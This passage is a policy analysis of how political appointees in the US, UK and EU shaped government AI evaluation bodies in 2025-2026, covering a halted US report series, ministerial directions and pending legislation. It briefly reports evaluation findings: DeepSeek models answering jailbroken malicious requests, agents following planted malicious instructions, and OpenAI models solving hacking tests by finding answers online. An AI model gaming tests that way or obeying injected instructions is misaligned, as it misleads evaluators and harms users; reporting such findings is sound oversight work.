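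| Reports are still stopped in November | Explains it | Explains it only in part | Weak |
| The testing framework stays unreleased | Possible | Explains secret thresholds, not a secret framework | Possible |
| Staff move towards the White House | Explains it | Weak | Explains it, and is the reason given |
| DualChem appears in October | Hard to explain | Explains it, since the questions stayed private | Neutral |

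**Security caution** is the most plausible explanation of how the halt began. The Journal linked the directive to fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government took such fears seriously enough to press Anthropic in June to disable new models on security grounds, as PBS reported in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Caution also fits the decision to let testing continue in private, since an official who feared the findings would have had more reason to stop the tests.

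Caution explains the breadth of the halt less well. DualChem shows that an evaluator can publish results on a dangerous subject while keeping the test secret. Scale released overall scores but held back the data, partly so that models could not learn the answers. The centre could presumably have done the same for hacking or biology. Caution also does not easily explain the length of the halt. The pause was reportedly meant to last while the administration carried out the June order. The framework that the order called for was ready in August, yet the reports had not resumed by November. The agencies may still be building the classified test, which would be a reason to wait, but nobody has said publicly that this is the reason.

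The choice of agencies raises a further doubt. The NSA has expertise in cybersecurity, as Budd's letter acknowledges. But the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. Officials whose main concern was handling dangerous information competently would probably not give part of the job to a depleted agency and leave out the unit already doing similar work.

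**Poor coordination** explains that choice rather better, and the evidence for it is broad. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in the month of the halt, and the departure of two of the president's main AI advisers. The order had given Cairncross's office a consulting role. Congress created that office in 2021 to oversee the executive branch's response to cyber problems, and Lawfare doubts that it was driving the response to Mythos at all. By October the centre had an acting head at NIST and a secretary at Commerce, two people at the White House wanted to manage it, and an intelligence director was coordinating AI policy across the government.

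Poor coordination explains why decisions were late, duplicated or reversed better than it explains which decisions officials made. A poorly coordinated government could easily publish a page on Tuesday and delete it the following Monday, or finish a framework and then fail to agree on who should announce it. But if Commerce hired Burns without asking the White House, poor coordination explains the embarrassment and not why somebody objected to Burns. It is also a poor explanation for a silence of five months, during which a senator and other members of Congress asked about it. Of the three explanations, this one is the least damaging to the officials involved, so an anonymous official's use of it should carry somewhat less weight.

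**Political control** is the simplest explanation for the Burns case, if the reported reason is right. It also fits the halt, the secrecy of the framework and the new reporting line. But several facts don't fit well with a plan to protect the AI industry from bad news. OpenAI, which had as much to fear from the centre's tests as anyone, publicly called for the government to strengthen the centre a week before the Journal's story. The halt also appears to have stopped reports that the administration wanted. Budd argued for resuming publication partly because the centre had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models, and a government interested only in convenient findings would have kept publishing those reports.

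The GLM-5.3 item might suggest that it did, at least later. If the centre publishes test results for Chinese models and withholds them for American ones, the reason could be political selection or security caution. Attackers can already study an openly available Chinese model, so a report on its weaknesses reveals little, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might reveal a lot. American models that anyone can download provide a better test, because security caution gives little reason to withhold results on those. If the centre reported on open Chinese models but not on comparable American ones, political selection would be much more likely than caution to be the explanation.

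On the present record, poor coordination probably contributed to most of these events, and security caution probably helped to start the halt. But these factors don't fully explain the events without some political control, because political appointees decided, or reportedly decided, who would lead the centre, whether its reports would be published and whom its senior staff would answer to. They did this without new legislation, while a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), proposed to establish such a centre in law. There is much less evidence on whether appointees also controlled what the centre's findings said.

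### Has anyone documented an altered finding?

None of the accounts above, including those from the critics quoted by the AP and its two former officials, gives an example of a changed score, a softened conclusion or a rewritten summary. The Journal reported that finished work was withheld from the public. That is suppression whatever the motive, though the motive affects whether it was justified.

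The lack of a documented case of an altered report is only mildly reassuring, because the centre had stopped issuing the kind of report that someone would want to alter, and current staff have reason to be careful about speaking. But the AP's sources were willing to describe the new reporting line, and they would have had good reason to mention an altered result if they knew of one.

A subtler problem arose in the summer. Mitchell reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models over their offensive cyber capabilities and lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that researchers from the centre had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre is part of the Commerce Department, so its view bore directly on a decision by its own superiors. That view may have helped get the controls lifted, which would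 be to the credit of both the centre and the department. But outsiders knew of the finding only through Anthropic, which benefited from it. They had no report to show how many attacks the researchers had tried or whether "extraordinarily strong" was the researchers' own phrase.

Companies will rarely volunteer unfavourable results. When an evaluation body cannot publish its findings but the companies it tests can quote them, the public hears mostly good news, even if every quotation is accurate and nobody in government has altered a draft.

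An investigator with access to the centre's files could settle much of the question using the June directive or any written trace of it, a list of the evaluations completed since then, and the successive drafts of each one. Drafts that stop in June with a note about classified methods would support the cautious explanation, while White House edits that softened the conclusions would support the political one.

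## Deciding which choices stay with elected officials

Political appointees made several decisions about the US centre in 2026, and some decisions of that kind are a normal part of government. Someone has to decide how much money an evaluation body gets, which dangers matter most and what to do when a test goes badly. Telling interference from ordinary government therefore requires a line between the choices that belong to elected officials and those that belong to evaluators.

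### What is true and what to do about it

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) is the standard source for the distinction between risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment means establishing what the danger is and how large it is, while risk management means deciding what to do about it, given the costs, the law and what the public wants. Congress asked for the study in the early 1980s, when critics were challenging US regulatory decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and many other substances, to find out how to make the underlying science more reliable and objective.

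In the earlier example, the finding that a model completes a dangerous task in 72% of sets of ten attempts is risk assessment. Deciding whether to warn hospitals, accept the danger or ask the company to delay the release is risk management. An official who dislikes the 72% figure may choose any of those responses but may not change the figure.

The committee recommended no radical reorganisation. It thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving the assessors to another office would not fix. The same is true of AI, since a body with perfect legal protection but only two days' access to a model will still learn little about it. But organisation matters more when data is suppressed than when it is incomplete.

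The main criticism of the distinction is that assessment involves value judgements too. One is how much evidence should be enough for a warning, a problem that philosophers of science call inductive risk. The answer depends on how bad missing a dangerous model would be compared with raising a false alarm, which evaluators can't determine through technical skill. If missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad, they should warn whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Evaluators who put the chance at 30% should therefore warn in the first case but not in the second, on the same evidence.

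Other value judgements are harder to see. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the US centre combined scores from five fields into one measure of capability and gave each field equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable, but it reflects a judgement about what matters. The Chinese model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics contest but scored about 32% against GPT-5.5's 71% on a set of hacking challenges. A reader who worries mainly about cyberattacks would want hacking to count for more, which would widen the gap between the two models.

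So an assessment mixes questions of fact and value. They can still be partly separated, because officials can make the large value choices openly and in advance. The small ones, such as what to do with a run that crashed, are far too numerous for a minister to decide. Evaluators can make many of them visible by publishing the separate scores beside the total, as the centre did, so that readers with other priorities can reweight the scores. The 1983 committee also proposed a Board on Risk Assessment Methods under the National Academy of Sciences, which would have put disputes about method before scientists outside the agencies.

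### The case for political control

Voters elect a government to run the executive, and they can't vote out a chief evaluator. If evaluators set their own agenda, they steer public money and attention without answering to anybody. This is a strong argument for letting ministers choose priorities and decide how to respond to results, but a poor one for letting them alter results, because voters who get a false account of a test can't judge what the minister did about it. The concern about unelected officials is stronger for a supervisor such as the EU AI Office, which could reduce it by having one group of officials test the model and another decide on the penalty.

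Experts also have biases and ties. Many evaluators come from AI companies, or from a research community with firm views about which dangers are serious, and they may sincerely overrate the ones they have spent years studying. But letting a minister edit the findings only replaces their biases and ties with the minister's. Fixing plans in advance and having outsiders repeat the tests do more good, because they counter bias from both evaluators and ministers. There is also some evidence that government evaluators will publish unflattering results about companies in their own country. NIST reported that OpenAI's models had solved hacking challenges by finding the answers online, GPT-5 three times and o3 once, and that it had not caught DeepSeek's models doing this. That is a small technical finding, though, and publishing it had little consequence for anyone.

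A third argument is that ministers may know things the evaluators don't. An intelligence agency might have learned that a hostile group is attempting the task being tested, which would make a modest success rate matter more than it seems. That is a good reason to connect evaluators with the security services, as both countries have done. But such intelligence affects what to test and how to respond, not how often the model succeeded. Officials can attach a classified assessment to the finding without changing it. If, however, intelligence indicates that the test itself went wrong, for instance because the company supplied a weakened model, evaluators with security clearance should see the evidence and make the correction themselves.

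Finally, closeness to power may bring influence and money. ABC News reports the argument that bringing the US centre nearer to President Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more funding. The UK institute is at the centre of its government and has a far larger budget, but one comparison can't show that closeness is the reason. An evaluation body can also be close to power without giving up control of its reports, since its head could brief the prime minister every week and still make the final decision on what every report says.

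### The changes of name and remit in 2025

The British government renamed its AI evaluation body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

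Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair. He wrote that other programmes in the department were dealing with bias and that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He placed a copy of the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament.

This direction was legitimate because it concerned what to study, not what to find, and because the minister signed it, gave reasons and sent it to the MP best placed to object. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. They may well have been right that the new remit was worse, but a bad priority is for Parliament to debate, and Kyle's letter gave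 it the material to do so.

The direction did leave it unclear who, if anyone, would test frontier models for bias. Kyle named two programmes, one that supports the development of solutions to bias and one that works on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely. The letter does not say that either would test frontier models for bias, so the institute could drop the subject without another body taking it up. The press release also said that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start, so readers could not tell whether any testing had stopped. A minister who removes a subject from a body's remit should say who will test it instead, or admit that nobody will.

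The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic that was intended to help the economy grow. A separate government unit had negotiated it, but Kyle was now responsible for both the partnership with Anthropic and the evaluators who test its models. Ministers who promote an industry will often be in this position, which is a good reason to keep them away from individual results.

The US change came on 3 June. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the renamed centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

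Lutnick was entitled to choose those subjects. The word "demonstrable" is more troublesome, because evaluators often run a test to find out whether a risk can be demonstrated. A strict reading would exclude early work on dangers nobody has yet demonstrated, such as models acting against their developers' wishes. In his letter, Kyle explicitly kept that risk under consideration. It would be safer for a minister to name the risks and let evaluators judge how strong the evidence is for each.

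CIO Dive also quoted Lutnick as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Although this is a political opinion rather than an instruction, an evaluator about to recommend stronger safeguards might reasonably take it as a hint about which findings would be unwelcome.

### Three instructions in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, which the AGORA policy archive reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The strategy gave the centre the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. Bullock (2025) welcomed this part in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. It is a good example of how to set a priority, because it specifies the risk to evaluate without prescribing what the evaluations should find.

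The plan also directed the centre to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". A government may ask about foreign propaganda, but the plan names only one country. Even if every result is accurate, the public learns about the political slant of Chinese models and nothing about that of American ones. The British instruction to test models wherever they come from avoids this problem. The words "as appropriate" are a second weakness because they let someone decide whether to publish after seeing the result.

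The plan's instruction closest to interference told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. In the government's defence, the framework is partly risk management because it advises people on what to do, and a government may decline to recommend diversity policies. But whether AI systems spread false information is a question of fact, and removing misinformation from a list of risks doesn't change whether they do.

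CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation in the first place. Outsiders could catch the mistake because the government had published the instruction. If an official had telephoned NIST with the same list of words, outsiders could not have compared the list with the framework.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, in response to the Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some were public, and the centre built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

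The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The differences in security were much larger. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, but NIST's announcement gives only the ratio, which could mean 4 answers in 100 against 1, or 40 against 10.

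One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, was 35% cheaper on average at a similar level of performance.

The announcement opens with these conclusions and then quotes Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's own disclaimer was far more cautious. MeriTalk reported that the centre described the results as preliminary, acknowledged known methodological limitations in its measurements, and said that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model". Lutnick's statement appeared near the top of the announcement and spread more widely than the disclaimer. Axios quoted a Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

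Lutnick was free to draw a policy conclusion from the evaluation. But including his statement in the evaluators' own announcement was a mild form of reshaping, because readers could easily take the statement for one of the findings.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, attacked the evaluation itself as a "political hit piece". Hartford builds openly available models with few refusals and so has an interest in the argument, but some of the criticisms deserve an answer:

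- **The comparison left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral.** Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and open models may generally have weaker safeguards. The evaluation did include one open American model, gpt-oss, but the announcement gives a single figure of 8% for the American group. A separate figure for gpt-oss would have helped to show whether the weakness came from DeepSeek or from openness.
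- **Outsiders cannot check private benchmarks.** This is true, but secrecy also stops developers from training their models on the answers. The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 shows why that matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about two months behind the American leaders, and on the centre's, which included private ones, about eight. The centre said it had committed itself to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.
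- **Nobody tested the American models for American bias.** This is the best of the criticisms, and it follows directly from the wording of the Action Plan.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study, offers a partial check on the political findings. It put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a baseline group. DeepSeek-R1 departed further than the baseline models in every category, which supports the centre's finding. The version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not, so a result for "DeepSeek" may depend on which copy the evaluators tested. On 100 questions about sensitive American politics, no model stood out. But most of the baseline models were Western, and a bias they all share would not show up as a departure. The paper warns that other baselines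 could give other results.

Later evaluations make it less likely that the centre skewed its results to suit Lutnick. In the 2026 test, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, which reversed a headline finding from 2025. NIST later found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. That is an American lead of about four months, too short to call domination. On this evidence, politics shaped the question and the presentation of the DeepSeek evaluation, but there is no sign that it shaped the measurements.

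### A workable division

Canada's *Statistics Act* (1985), as amended in 2017, makes a similar division for official statistics. The minister may direct the Chief Statistician on which statistics to produce. Before acting on such a direction, the Chief Statistician may require the minister to put it in writing and publish it. The Chief Statistician decides on methods and on the content and timing of releases, and must do so strictly on professional standards. Only the cabinet can override a decision on methods or procedures, and it must do so by a formal order, which the minister must lay before Parliament within 15 days.

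An AI evaluation body could adapt these rules as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks and kinds of model to test | Minister | A written direction, published before testing starts |
| What level of danger calls for government action | Minister, advised by evaluators | Fixed before the results, with the number of attempts stated |
| Prompts, token limits, benchmarks and scoring | Evaluators | A plan registered in advance |
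| Results, wording and summary | Evaluators | The minister may send factual corrections in writing |
| Date of publication | Evaluators | Any override needs a formal order, sent to the legislature |
| How to respond to the result | Minister | A separate statement in the minister's own name |

Two changes to the Canadian model seem worthwhile. First, Canada publishes a minister's direction only if the Chief Statistician asks for it, and a Chief Statistician who fears dismissal may not ask. For an AI body, publication should be automatic, with a short delay for urgent tests and a confidential annex where secrecy is necessary. Second, the Canadian act forbids ministers and the Chief Statistician from discriminating against individual companies when they use their powers, but an AI body needs a more specific rule. A direction could name a risk or a class of models, but it could not exempt a company,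 and it would have to require the same test of comparable models from every country. The Action Plan's instruction on Chinese propaganda would have broken this rule until it was extended to American models.

Kyle's letter shows that a minister can work in roughly this way without much trouble, although no law like Canada's required its publication and it came ten days after the announcement. The reported order to pause the US centre's reports in June 2026 concerned publication, so under such rules officials would have needed a formal order, perhaps signed by the president, and Congress would have received a copy within 15 days.

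Requiring ministers to publish their directions makes a private phone call to the body a breach of the rules, which gives whoever answers a reason to refuse, though it does not prevent the call. A greater weakness is that a minister could follow every rule and still direct the body to test nothing. Michael Kratsios told a congressional hearing that the US centre should concentrate on AI standards, MeriTalk reported. He did not propose ending testing, and a government may reasonably prefer standards. But a published, reasoned direction to write only standards would prevent all future findings. Only a duty to test that the minister cannot withdraw would rule that out, and the legislature would have to impose it.

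## Writing the mandate into law

Neither the US centre nor the UK institute has a statutory duty to test, and in 2026 the executive rearranged both without a vote. A statute would protect only what it covers, and the bill that has gone furthest towards giving the US centre a legal basis would have left most of that year's disputed decisions lawful.

### Four places to put an evaluation body

| Home | Who can abolish it | Who can redirect it | Who can leave its posts empty |
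|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a ministry (US centre, UK institute) | The minister or head of government | The minister, by instruction | The minister |
| Arm's-length body (UK Office for Budget Responsibility) | The legislature | The minister, within limits set by law | Usually the minister, who proposes the appointments |
| Multi-member commission (US Federal Election Commission) | The legislature | A majority of its members | Whoever appoints the members |
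| Office of the legislature (US Government Accountability Office) | The legislature | The legislature's leaders and committees | Varies, and can include the head of government |

Governments tend to start with a unit inside a ministry because a minister can set one up in weeks. The minister can also give its staff access to secret intelligence, but can close or move the unit as quickly as it was set up. When Burnham broke up the UK's science department in July 2026, members of the House of Lords asked whether the AI Security Institute could keep up its momentum. Computer Weekly quoted one of them, Lionel Tarassenko, who expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models".

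An arm's-length body has its own legal existence and staff, although a ministry usually funds it. Abolishing one requires legislation, which slows a hostile government but doesn't stop it. In August 2010, British ministers announced that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which oversaw the auditing of local councils, and it closed in March 2015. An AI evaluation body could publish many findings in four and a half years. Appointments are the weak point, because a law can more easily stop a minister from appointing an unqualified person than make the minister fill the post.

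A multi-member commission divides the agency head's power among several people, often from different parties, so replacing one of them changes less. But it can't act without a quorum. The Federal Election Commission needs four of its six members, and it lost its quorum in 2019 and again in 2025 because departing members had not been replaced. Commissions also decide slowly, which is a problem when a company offers access to a model for ten days before its release. They are better suited to deciding penalties than to running a laboratory.

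Ministers have the least influence over an office of the legislature. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, can publish findings that embarrass any department. Even so, the president nominates its head, and an acting head ran it for more than two and a half years from 2008. A legislature can also close its own office, as Congress did in 1995 when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. A legislative office would struggle more than the security services' own partners to get classified intelligence and unreleased models, so it would be better suited to overseeing the evaluators than to testing models itself.

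An arm's-length body looks like the best of the four for the testing itself. It can act as quickly as a ministry's unit once it exists, and closing it requires a public debate.

### The UK institute has no statute

Parliament has never passed an act creating the UK institute. Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026) describes how responsibility for the institute passed in July to a new AI Taskforce, which is chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former science minister, and reports directly to the prime minister. The prime minister needed no legislation for this, and he would need none to merge the institute into another team or close it.

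ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, says the government promised to make the institute a statutory body in its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations published in January 2025. ControlAI wants the institute to become a regulator, so it may be overstating the promise. No such law had followed by December 2026.

Several people in Parliament have pushed for legislation, mostly by asking for power over companies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a Lords exchange in which a member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that the company released them anyway. The member asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models. It also reports that on 16 July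 2026 another minister, asked about AI legislation, pointed to a forthcoming "regulation for growth" bill.

The closest step in 2026 towards putting the institute into statute was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the security of essential services. UK Parliament's *HL Bill 32*, a list of proposed amendments dated 21 August, includes one from Beeban Kidron that would override an exemption for some digital services if the Information Commission or the institute found that a service posed a risk to public safety. This would name the institute in an act and give it a role in deciding whether a service poses such a risk, but it would not establish the institute in law, set its duties or specify who appoints its head.

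That combination could make matters worse. If an act gives a decision to a unit whose staff a minister hires and manages, the minister gains much of the power over that decision. Currently, the institute can do little for a politician who wants to help a company, beyond writing a more lenient report. With Kidron's power, it could also spare the company from regulation.

In October the government said it would explore changes to the same bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes possible protections for hospitals and utilities, including against AI systems that evade human oversight, and better reporting of near misses. These plans concern other organisations' duties and would not change the institute's status.

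The lack of a statute also weakens the institute's link to Parliament. In a letter of 7 September, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until that week. Holidays and the reorganisation may explain the delay, but a committee that wants to know whether a minister has pressured the evaluators shouldn't have to wait two months. An act could require the director to appear on request.

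### The EU evaluator shares a house with the trade negotiators

The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis, though mostly for its tasks. The Commission created the Office by its own decision, but the AI Act requires the Commission to entrust the Office with supervising general-purpose models. So the Commission can't stop this supervision without new legislation, but it can reorganise the Office, replace its managers and move its staff.

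EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the Office some protection from the French, German and US governments. But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU. Most leading AI developers are American, so a damaging finding about one of them could reach the trade commissioner during tariff talks.

The Commission has already faced this conflict in competition law. In early September 2025 it was about to fine Google over its advertising technology when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly objected because of a pending tariff deal with the US. The Commission imposed the fine of €2.95 billion a few days later, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. The case is mildly encouraging because the fine went ahead, but postponing a test that the Office has not yet announced is easier than quietly dropping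 a fine after a long public investigation.

The EU has a better arrangement for food. After the mad cow disease crisis, it set up the European Food Safety Authority, a separate agency that assesses risks and publishes its opinions, while the Commission and the member states decide what to allow. A similar agency for AI could test models and publish the results, and the Commission would keep the power to impose fines and restrictions. Trade officials could then argue about the penalty, but the finding would already be public. The EU would have to staff another institution in a field where skilled people are scarce, and the legislation would probably take several years.

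### The AI Security and Innovation Act, clause by clause

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' record. MeriTalk had reported earlier that he wanted to make the centre's work on evaluations and standards permanent. The clauses below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the 22 June text that the House Science Committee adopted. To judge how useful they are, suppose they had been in force since the start of 2026.

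The bill would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre inside NIST and call it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Had it been law, the Secretary could not have abolished the centre or moved it out of NIST. An official change of name, such as the one to CAISSI, would also have needed an act of Congress. An informal name might not have, since Trump let the Defense Department call itself the Department of War in September 2025 without asking Congress. The bill would not have stopped three senior officials from moving to the White House, because it does not restrict the loan of the centre's staff.

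Under the bill, the Secretary appoints a director, who must have suitable experience. The Senate does not vote on the choice, and the director has no fixed term and no protection against removal. Under these terms, it would have been lawful to drop Collin Burns within days, whether or not he had taken office, and to leave the post vacant for a long time after Chris Fall resigned. The bill's three-month deadline for appointing a director runs from the day the act takes effect, so it applies only to the first appointment. The general federal limit on acting officials would not have helped either, because it covers only posts that need Senate confirmation.

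Under the bill, the director "shall" evaluate AI systems developed in the US and in countries that the law lists as foreign adversaries. This is the bill's most useful protection, because an instruction to test only Chinese models, or to write standards instead of testing, would have broken the law. But the clause sets no number of tests and no deadline, so evaluating one American system a year might satisfy it.

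The duty also depends on which systems count as "covered". An earlier U.S. House of Representatives draft, dated 16 June, left the definition to NIST's head and the director of the centre. The committee text requires them to write it with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency CISA, which gives three more political appointees a say in which models the centre has to test. But the definition must be public, unlike the one in Trump's June order, so outsiders could see whether it was written to exclude a particular company.

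**Access to the White House.** The director must have a place in any interagency White House process on AI policy. This would have given the centre a right to take part in drafting the June order, which in the end did not mention the centre. The director may also send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, so a Commerce Secretary could not keep an alarming result from the president's advisers.

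In 2026, however, the reported pressure came from the White House. Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, was one of the two officials due to oversee the centre's staff. The clause gives the director no equivalent right to send an assessment to Congress.

The director may publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". Under this clause, the director would have decided whether to halt the centre's reports in June. American lawyers disagree about whether a president may dictate a decision that an act assigns to a named official, so a director could have refused to halt them with some legal support. But the Secretary could have replaced that director immediately. A director who agreed with the halt, or wanted to avoid a conflict, could have stopped publication without giving a reason.

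The June 16 draft required the centre to publish its standards and guidelines. The committee text dropped that duty and added an integrity clause, under which the centre's publications follow NIST's internal review procedures as far as the director finds practicable. Review by scientists can protect a finding, because it gives the authors a record that the work was sound before anyone objected to it. But the clause doesn't exclude a second review by political officials. From July, the acting head of the centre was also the director of NIST, so the same person would have headed both the evaluators and their reviewers.

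**Developer consent.** Nobody may publish information that a developer has supplied to the centre unless the developer agrees, and no government may use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. It is unclear whether a test result counts as supplied information. If the rule covers only what the developer handed over, the centre may publish a score because it produced the score itself. But the score also reveals something about a model shared in confidence, and if the rule is read broadly enough to cover that, the developer can veto publication. A cautious director facing the developer's lawyers would probably choose the broad reading.

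The effect would be uneven. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so the centre can test them without receiving anything from the company and publish what it likes, but it might need permission to publish results for an unreleased American model. Anthropic could still have announced that the centre found its safeguards "extraordinarily strong" while refusing to let it publish the details. The ban on regulatory use might also have complicated the export controls on Anthropic's models that summer, if the Commerce Department relied on anything the company had handed over for testing.

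The director may not make or enforce regulations. This would have changed nothing in 2026, since the centre had no such power, but it gives companies less reason to lobby against the centre's independence.

**Reports to Congress.** Each year the Secretary, not the centre's director, must send two committees a report on the centre's budget, priorities and staffing, and on how American and adversary AI compare. The report need not list the evaluations the centre has completed or withheld, so the members of Congress who had been asking since August why the centre's reports had stopped would not have found the answer in it.

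**Expiry.** The whole section lapses five years after enactment. The time limit is reasonable because an AI law written in 2026 may be out of date by 2031. But the centre would spend its last year or two seeking renewal from politicians who favour the companies it was testing. The section could also lapse without a vote, whereas repealing it would take a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

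The committee's members knew the text was unfinished. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte withdrew proposals to raise the centre's authorised budget and remove a cap on hiring technical experts, saying the right figures were not yet clear. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), also withdrawn, would have added misalignment and sabotage by models to the threats the bill names. The bill's list is not exhaustive, so the centre could study these threats anyway, but a director would find it easier to defend work that the act mentions.

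### How the other bills differ, and how far they have got

House Science Committee records show that the committee sent H.R. 9363 to the full House by 29 votes to 0. None of the summer's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A similar bill left the same committee in September 2024 and went no further, according to Congress Docket's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

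| Bill | Who would run the office | Main difference from H.R. 9363 | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | A director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | The centre would certify private auditors | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | A new under secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary | A regulator that licenses private verifiers | Introduced in July, since revised |
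| S. 3952 | A centre in NIST | Reports and audits by outside watchdogs | Not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval required before a model's release | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

The Great American AI Act is much broader than H.R. 9363. Cybersecurity Dive describes a 269-page draft that would write the centre into law and have it certify "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers. The bill would also override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Overriding state laws is one of the most contested questions in American AI policy, so lawmakers who want to protect evaluators may vote against the bill because of it, a problem H.R. 9363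 avoids.

In July the draft's sponsors, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security make rules and license verifiers (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions the centre and that the Secretary would choose the under secretary without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. Confirmation would let senators question a candidate in public, but it could also leave the post empty for months.

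Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) summarises S. 3952, the Senate's bill to create the centre, as requiring reports and audits by the GAO and an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal department. This is a clear advantage over H.R. 9363, which has no such provision. If the audits cover the centre's evaluations, the auditors could ask for the June directive and compare the list of finished reports with the published ones.

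The newest bills would give the government much more power over companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release.

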